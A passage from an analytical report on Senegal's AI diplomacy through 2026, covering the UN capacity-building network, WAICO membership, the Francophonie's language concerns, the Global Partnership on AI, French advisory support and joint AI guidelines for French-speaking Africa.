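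Diouf also spoke for a network of AI capacity-building centres. Kenya and Saudi Arabia launched it at the General Assembly in 2025, and its members developed it through consultations in India, Senegal and Geneva. In allAfrica's *Le pays plaide pour une coopération mondiale inclusive* (2026), an article from Le Soleil, Diouf thanks the centres in fifteen countries: Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Niger, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Trinidad and Tobago, and Vietnam. The European Union hosts another. The centres are supposed to share expertise, train people, widen access to data and computing power, support local innovation and help governments with national AI strategies.

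Here Diouf was speaking for a group that includes both China and the European Union. His statement had to be acceptable to all its members, so it is weaker evidence of Senegal's own priorities than his remarks as co-chair. He recalled that the Compact and the Assembly's resolutions call for closer cooperation on AI, and said every state needs skills to take part fairly in governing it. He then welcomed three of the Secretary-General's recommendations: a Global Fund for AI, a platform to coordinate donors, and arrangements for contributions in kind.

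The advisory body had outlined the fund in 2024. Governments and companies would contribute money or resources in kind, which could be computing time, software, datasets or trainers. Independent governors would collect these contributions and use them, partly through the network of centres, to provide computing time, data and testing tools to developers in countries that cannot afford them. A donor platform would presumably track who pays for what, so that two donors do not finance the same course while another country gets none.

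The two smaller proposals meet the objections donors raised to Abdoulaye Wade's fund in 2003 better than a new fund does. A coordinating platform uses existing channels and costs little. Gifts in kind suit companies that own a lot of hardware and would rather lend it than give money. But a country that receives time on a foreign company's servers depends on the donor's terms and owns no equipment afterwards. Cash would be more useful to a government that wants AI to run on machines inside Senegal.

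Contributions to the fund would be voluntary, which was also the main weakness of the Digital Solidarity Fund. Le Soleil's account of the speech mentions no sum, and no pledge from Senegal or anyone else. Wade, by contrast, had contributed Senegalese money when he asked others to pay.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue closed, Diouf signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on Senegal's behalf in Shanghai. China's president, Xi Jinping, presided over the ceremony. Ndongo (2026) reports this in *Intelligence artificielle*, based on a communiqué from Diouf's ministry.

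China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organisation a year earlier. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, describes how the organisation works in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A Council takes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also set up working groups and admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The headquarters are in Shanghai, and the members had not yet settled the leadership when SESEC wrote.

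WAICO has three priorities. The first is capacity-building through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to connect countries that need AI systems with those that make them, and to encourage joint work on open-source software. The third is to support the UN, in particular by carrying out the Global Digital Compact.

Twenty-nine states founded the organisation and eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC lists them by region and counts Russia with Asia.

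| Region | Founders | Later members |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Senegal, Algeria, Cameroon, Congo-Brazzaville, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
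| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Ten of the founders are African, and Senegal is the only one from West Africa. Nigeria, Ghana, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire, which all rank above Senegal in the index on responsible AI, did not join. Neither did the United States, India, Japan or any EU member state.

According to Ndongo, the ministry's communiqué presents WAICO as a way for states to cooperate more closely on the challenges of fast-moving AI. Diallo (2026) makes a more political case in *L'Initiative pour la gouvernance mondiale propulse le Sud global vers la modernité*, a guest column for Xinhua, China's state news agency. He argues that a few developed countries have often dominated the writing of AI rules, while African states, nearly a third of the UN's members, remain a "silent majority". He adds that in December 2025 Senegal became a founding member of the Group of Friends of Global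 Governance, which supports a Chinese initiative on reforming international institutions. Diallo does not speak for the Senegalese government, and Xinhua had an obvious interest in printing the column, but his argument is close to the one Wade made in 2003.

A more practical reason to join early is that founders can influence how the Council works and which working groups it creates, instead of having to accept what others have already decided.

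SESEC mainly worries that members may in practice end up with "Chinese-led standards". This could happen without WAICO imposing anything, because most of its members have limited technical capacity and China is by far their strongest supplier of AI. If Chinese institutions train a country's engineers and Chinese firms provide its systems, its officials will tend to write rules and tenders around what they know. Replacing those systems later would be expensive. SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and treats the outcome as open. SESEC is not a neutral observer, since European standards bodies compete with Chinese ones for influence, but the mechanism it fears is plausible.

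WAICO answers that any state may join, that it respects national sovereignty and that it exists partly to help the UN. Guterres attended the signing, which lends this some weight. But a general commitment to the UN has little effect on which technical specifications a working group recommends or whose equipment a training course uses. WAICO could also compete with the UN for the same work. Seven of the fifteen countries on Diouf's list of capacity-building centres belong to WAICO, and their governments may lack the staff or money to participate fully in both.

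Senegal also works with partners other than China. Within weeks of the signing, the government presented its plans for a "Senegal AI Factory" at a Tokyo meeting of the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started with the other G7 countries in 2023. Senegal is also a member of the Global Partnership on AI. Belonging to rival groups gives it alternatives if one partner offers poor terms, but it also means more work for a small diplomatic service, and the government has already admitted to poor coordination with its missions abroad on digital matters.

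After signing the agreement, Senegal still had to ratify it. Under article 96 of Senegal's constitution, the president can ratify an agreement on international organisation only after parliament passes a law authorising it. SESEC counts every signatory as a member, so Senegal's place on its list does not show that it has ratified the agreement.

### Niang's appeal of October 2026

On 23 October 2026, the UN marked its 81st anniversary at its new premises in Diamniadio, a new town outside Dakar. Foreign Minister Cheikh Niang used the occasion to call for "rational, inclusive, equitable and humanist" use of AI and again stressed the role the UN should play in governing it, according to allAfrica's *Anniversaire de l'ONU* (2026), a report from Senegal's national news agency. He also recalled that the New Deal Technologique aims to raise the digital sector's share of national output to 15% by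 2034 and to create 350,000 direct and indirect jobs.

The occasion called for praise of the UN, and the report records no proposal from him about what the organisation should do next. Still, his emphasis, coming from the foreign ministry three months after Senegal signed up to WAICO, suggests that the government sees the Shanghai organisation as an addition to the UN's work on AI, not a replacement for it.

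## Senegal, France and the Francophonie on AI, to November 2026

Senegal has a stronger position in the Francophonie than in most international organisations. Its first president, Léopold Sédar Senghor, was one of the four leaders behind the founding of the institutional Francophonie at Niamey in 1970, with Hamani Diori of Niger, Habib Bourguiba of Tunisia and Prince Norodom Sihanouk of Cambodia, according to *Sénégal* (2026), a Le Soleil article on allAfrica. Senghor's successor, Abdou Diouf, headed the OIF from 2003 to 2014. A Senegalese proposal on AI would therefore have a good chance of being heard there. So far the OIF has mostly treated AI as a question of language and culture, on which French and Senegalese interests only partly overlap.

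### French, Wolof and the case for a francophone voice

The OIF's argument begins with training data, the enormous collections of text from which language models learn. A model trained mostly on English text tends to write better in English than in French, and to cover the laws, books and history of English-speaking countries more fully. This is why the OIF complained to the UN General Assembly in December 2025 about the dominance of a single language.

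A related concern is "discoverability", meaning how easily people come across content they were not looking for. Search engines and recommendation systems now determine much of this, and chatbots often answer a question without sending the reader to another site. A Senegalese film or newspaper can be online and still reach almost nobody. In the OIF's *Appel de Phnom Penh* (2026), a text on cultural heritage from its November summit in Cambodia, French-speaking leaders expressed concern that digital technology could make cultures and languages more uniform.

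Negotiating in French also has a practical benefit, since delegates who can do so need not wait for a translation before they object to a draft. For example, the French version of one paper that Senegal sent to the ITU in August 2026 went online on 28 August, a month before the meeting, according to the ITU's *Guidelines for ethical, inclusive and responsible artificial intelligence in French-speaking Africa* (2026). The English version followed on 15 September and the Russian on 25 September, three days before delegates met. French speakers more often have to wait themselves, because so many international drafts are first written in English.

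Most Senegalese mainly use Wolof, Pulaar, Serer or other national languages in daily life. French is the official language, but people learn it chiefly at school. A better French chatbot would help civil servants, lawyers and students, but would do little for a farmer who speaks only Wolof. It could even widen the gap within Senegal, because people who read French already have easier access to public services, as the government acknowledged in its twenty-year report to the ITU. Replacing AI built around English with AI built around French would also be a questionable form of independence, since French is the language of Senegal's former colonial ruler.

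One reply is that Senegal's laws, court rulings and administrative files are in French, so any AI system for a ministry has to handle French well. French can also help with Wolof, since developers build translation systems from paired texts and Senegalese institutions already have a great deal of French material that could be paired with Wolof translations. Wolof speakers alone are a small market for a large AI company, but a bloc of several dozen governments might get its attention.

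The last reply works only if the bloc bargains for African languages too, and the evidence on that is mixed. In paragraph 17 of the OIF's *Déclaration de Phnom Penh* (2026), the leaders stressed the strategic importance of data "from" the French-speaking world, which covers Wolof recordings from Dakar as well as French novels. But when the declaration discusses a specific channel, it supports the broadcaster TV5 for making French-language programmes easier to find and helping people learn French. For now, Senegal's plan to collect text in national languages is a better answer to the objection than anything the OIF has adopted.

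### The Global Partnership on AI and the Paris summit

France and Canada led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020. It brings governments together with experts from universities, companies and civil society, and has been part of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, since July 2024. Before the Paris AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, France's ambassador to Senegal, Christine Fages, wrote in a column that Senegal was the only African country in the partnership, according to the summary in SenePlus' *L'IA, modèle de cohésion*.

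She was right. A list on the GPAI's website from 2024, when India chaired the partnership, has 29 members, and Senegal is the only African one. The later list in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* has 46 countries and the European Union, and Senegal is still the only African member. The North Africa Post's *Morocco to join Global Partnership on AI* reported that Morocco and Rwanda were among seven countries that expressed interest in joining at a meeting alongside the Paris summit, after the existing members had approved their applications. Of the seven, only Malta appears on the OECD's later list. A country must exchange letters with the OECD to complete its membership, and the other six may not have done so. Both lists are also consistent with the Government of Senegal's more modest claim that it was the first African member.

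Members take part on an equal footing and admit new ones by consensus, so Senegal could in principle block an applicant. New members must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that they actively promote responsible AI, have experts to nominate and pay €20,000 a year. The fee is small, but finding the experts may be harder for a poor country. The OECD adopted its principles in 2019, before the partnership existed, and 28 of the 46 countries are European. Being the only African member is thus a distinction for Senegal and a sign of how little the partnership hears from Africa. No Senegalese proposal to it is on record. (Senegal, Brazil and Serbia are the only countries that belong to both this partnership and WAICO, the organisation that China launched in July 2026.)

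Fages also wrote that Senegal was one of the 15 members of the Paris summit's steering committee. The claim is plausible, but she is the only source for it, and she was promoting a French event to Senegalese readers. She did not say what Senegal had done on the committee. The aims she described for France are close to Senegal's own. France wanted to make the AI market less concentrated and planned an initiative to share computing power, structured datasets, open tools and training. She added that only seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none.

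Senegal signed the AI Action Summit's final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, as did Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. In all, 61 countries and regional blocs signed, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, and a British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. The statement imposes no legal duties, so signing it committed Senegal to little. The signature shows that the government accepted the French agenda, but not that it helped to write it.

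### French support and digital sovereignty

France has a more direct role in Senegal's national policy. Expertise France, the French state's technical cooperation agency, helps the Senegalese government develop and carry out its national AI strategy, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Stratégie Nationale IA du Sénégal* (2025). The project summary still ties the strategy to Macky Sall's Plan Sénégal Émergent, so the French support probably began during his presidency.

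The OECD lists preserving national sovereignty among the aims of that strategy. Relying on a French agency to pursue this aim creates some tension but does not contradict it, because a government can take foreign advice and keep control if its own officials can judge the advice and reject it. Control becomes doubtful when the advisers also write the technical specifications. This risk applies to French advice as much as to Chinese training programmes.

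The headline of SenePlus' *Le Sénégal signe un protocole d'accord avec Google* presents the memorandum of understanding as a step towards a "sovereign cloud". The communiqué quoted in the article describes a more ordinary arrangement, in which start-ups and small firms get access to Google's AI tools, cloud and cybersecurity services. Whether a cloud run by a foreign company can be sovereign depends on who holds the encryption keys, which country's courts can demand the data, and how easily the customer can move it elsewhere. Senegal could replace Expertise France with another adviser in a few months, but moving a government's files and software out of a cloud can take years. Senegalese officials also talked to Meta and Nvidia about using open-source AI in public administration.

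### From Villers-Cotterêts to Phnom Penh

At their October 2024 summit in Villers-Cotterêts, France, the members of the OIF issued a call for a digital space of integrity and trust. The call is mainly about the reliability of information. Two years later, the leaders recalled it, reaffirmed their commitment to protecting the quality and integrity of information online, and praised a network of French-speaking media regulators for its talks with digital platforms. A shared approach helps because a platform can ignore one small country's regulator more easily than a whole group. But the OIF cannot sanction a company that does not cooperate.

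The Phnom Penh Declaration, adopted at the summit of 15 and 16 November 2026, covers AI more directly. Paragraph 14 recognises AI as a way to raise productivity and modernise economies. In paragraph 15, the leaders "demand" that people remain at the centre of the change, and warn that biased algorithms and manipulated information harm the most vulnerable. Paragraph 16 calls for AI that protects cultural diversity and for fair pay for creators, in line with copyright. Paragraph 17, on data, is the closest to the language argument. According to the OIF's *Clôture du 20e Sommet de la Francophonie à Phnom Penh*, the Declaration also calls for a stronger French-speaking voice in global digital governance, particularly at the AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

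The demands on pay and data conflict. If developers must pay for every book and article, writers gain, but a small laboratory in Dakar may be unable to afford the text it needs, while a large foreign company can. If the text is free, both can build models with it. Cheaper licences for public research would ease the conflict, but the two paragraphs include no such measure. Paragraphs 14 to 17 also do not mention computing power or money for poorer members, which matter most for the AI divide. These four paragraphs suit the interests of France, with its large publishing and film industries, at least as well as those of Senegal.

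In a separate text, the *Résolution sur les situations de crise, de sortie de crise* (2026), the OIF expresses alarm at the malicious use of AI as a threat to peace and international stability. Senegal took a similar position in the UN's disarmament committee in 2025 but went further by supporting binding norms.

As a member, Senegal shares responsibility for all these texts, but there is no record that it proposed the AI paragraphs. Le Soleil's article on President Bassirou Diomaye Faye's arrival, based partly on a communiqué from his office, lists Senegal's aims as peace, dialogue and cooperation, and does not mention AI. *Francophonie : au terme du sommet de Phnom Penh* (Kebe, 2026) reports that Faye thanked his Cambodian hosts at the summit's close and reaffirmed his commitment to unity and solidarity. This is consistent with his speeches at the UN, where he has also left AI largely to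 his ministers and diplomats.

The OIF held its first Forum on Digital Governance in Geneva. *La Francophonie Convenes First Digital Governance Forum* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the event as adding a language-based layer to African work on AI. The forum could give Senegal a place to raise the issues of Wolof and computing power before the 2027 summit.

### Faye and the OIF's leadership

Faye was much more active in Phnom Penh on the choice of the OIF's next secretary general. The four candidates included the incumbent, Louise Mushikiwabo of Rwanda, who wanted a third term. The leaders could not agree on a candidate or on whether to hold a vote. After a long closed session on 16 November, they extended Mushikiwabo's term by a year and postponed the election to 2027.

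The Senegalese press credited Faye with breaking the deadlock, but three articles on his role all rely on one enthusiastic source, Adama Sow, a media expert who holds a post in an association of online publishers. Sow (2026), in *Francophonie : à Phnom Penh, Bassirou Diomaye Faye sauve l'OIF*, writes that Faye brought a first group of leaders together on the Sunday, consulted all sides and then made the proposals that his peers accepted. Mansaly (2026), in *Election à l'OIF*, gives a similar account, taken from Sow. Xalima's *Sommet de la Francophonie* (2026) traces the story to a Facebook post by Sow and asks in its headline whether Faye really broke the deadlock.

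Other accounts differ on who proposed the one-year extension. The OIF's communiqué credits Cambodia, which chaired the summit. Rwanda's foreign minister, Olivier Nduhungirehe, told Radio France Internationale that his government had suggested two years, and that he had put the idea to the leaders of Senegal, Togo and Benin before it was shortened to one. His account appears in allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), in which he also accuses France of pressing states to back the Romanian candidate, Dacian Ciolos.

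These versions are partly compatible, since Faye may have helped to cut the extension to a year before Cambodia formally proposed it. The Rwandan minister had no obvious reason to flatter Senegal, so his remark is fairly good evidence that Faye was among the leaders whose agreement mattered, but it does not support the claim that he saved the summit alone. The episode suggests that Senegal has influence in the OIF and can use it when its president takes an interest. The episode had nothing to do with AI, but it may slow the OIF's work on AI, because the organisation will prepare for Geneva while it rewrites its electoral rules and looks for a new leader.

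### The guidelines for French-speaking Africa

Senegal's most substantial joint text on AI with other French-speaking countries came from outside the OIF. In July 2026, around the time of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Mali and Senegal announced common guidelines for ethical, inclusive and responsible AI. According to AI4D's *Six French-speaking African countries adopt a common framework*, Niyel, the advocacy organisation that later ran the parliamentary workshop in Dakar, started the discussions and guided the work until the text was final. Researchers, technical experts and directors-general from the six digital ministries took part. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry supported the project.

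The ministries helped write the guidelines, but the advocacy group Niyel initiated them, and foreign donors supported it. Here, too, African governments pursued digital sovereignty with outside help.

The guidelines rest on seven principles, including transparency, human rights, digital sovereignty and inclusion. They set five priorities: data governance, inclusion, training, local innovation and regional cooperation. They are meant to help governments write AI policies, carry them out and evaluate the results. Senegal had not yet evaluated its national strategy by April 2026.

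Burkina Faso's digital minister, Aminata Zerbo/Sabané, publicly endorsed the guidelines as reflecting "our values, our languages, and our African realities". Aly Cherif, a senior digital official in Guinea, warned that imported systems could worsen imbalances of power and discrimination. Symerre Grey-Johnson of AUDA-NEPAD urged governments, companies and researchers to take up the guidelines. AI4D quotes no Senegalese official, but it cites the Senegalese academic Seydina Moussa Ndiaye as an expert. He wants the guidelines to inform the work of the African Union, UNESCO, the ITU and the UN.

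Senegal's government then submitted the guidelines to the ITU, which was firmer backing than a quotation would have been. It did so on 12 August 2026, the same day it submitted its paper about national AI infrastructure, for a study group meeting on 28 September. In the abstract, it says that the six governments developed the guidelines with research and regional institutions so that they could shape AI by their own priorities "rather than having AI forced upon them". Senegal has made this argument since 2003, and five other governments now support it. The guidelines had already gone to the Global Dialogue as a written contribution.

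They are a reference text that governments may use when they draft laws, although AI4D writes that the six countries "adopted" them and the ITU abstract calls them a "common regulatory framework". A Senegalese company that ignored them would break no law unless parliament had put the same rule into a statute. The Dakar workshop was therefore more important than it looked, because Niyel was bringing the subject to deputies who can pass binding rules.

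Regional cooperation will be the hardest of the five priorities. Burkina Faso and Mali left ECOWAS in January 2025 and announced two months later that they were leaving the OIF too. The six governments therefore cannot rely on either organisation to align their laws, and would have to do it through the African Union or among themselves.
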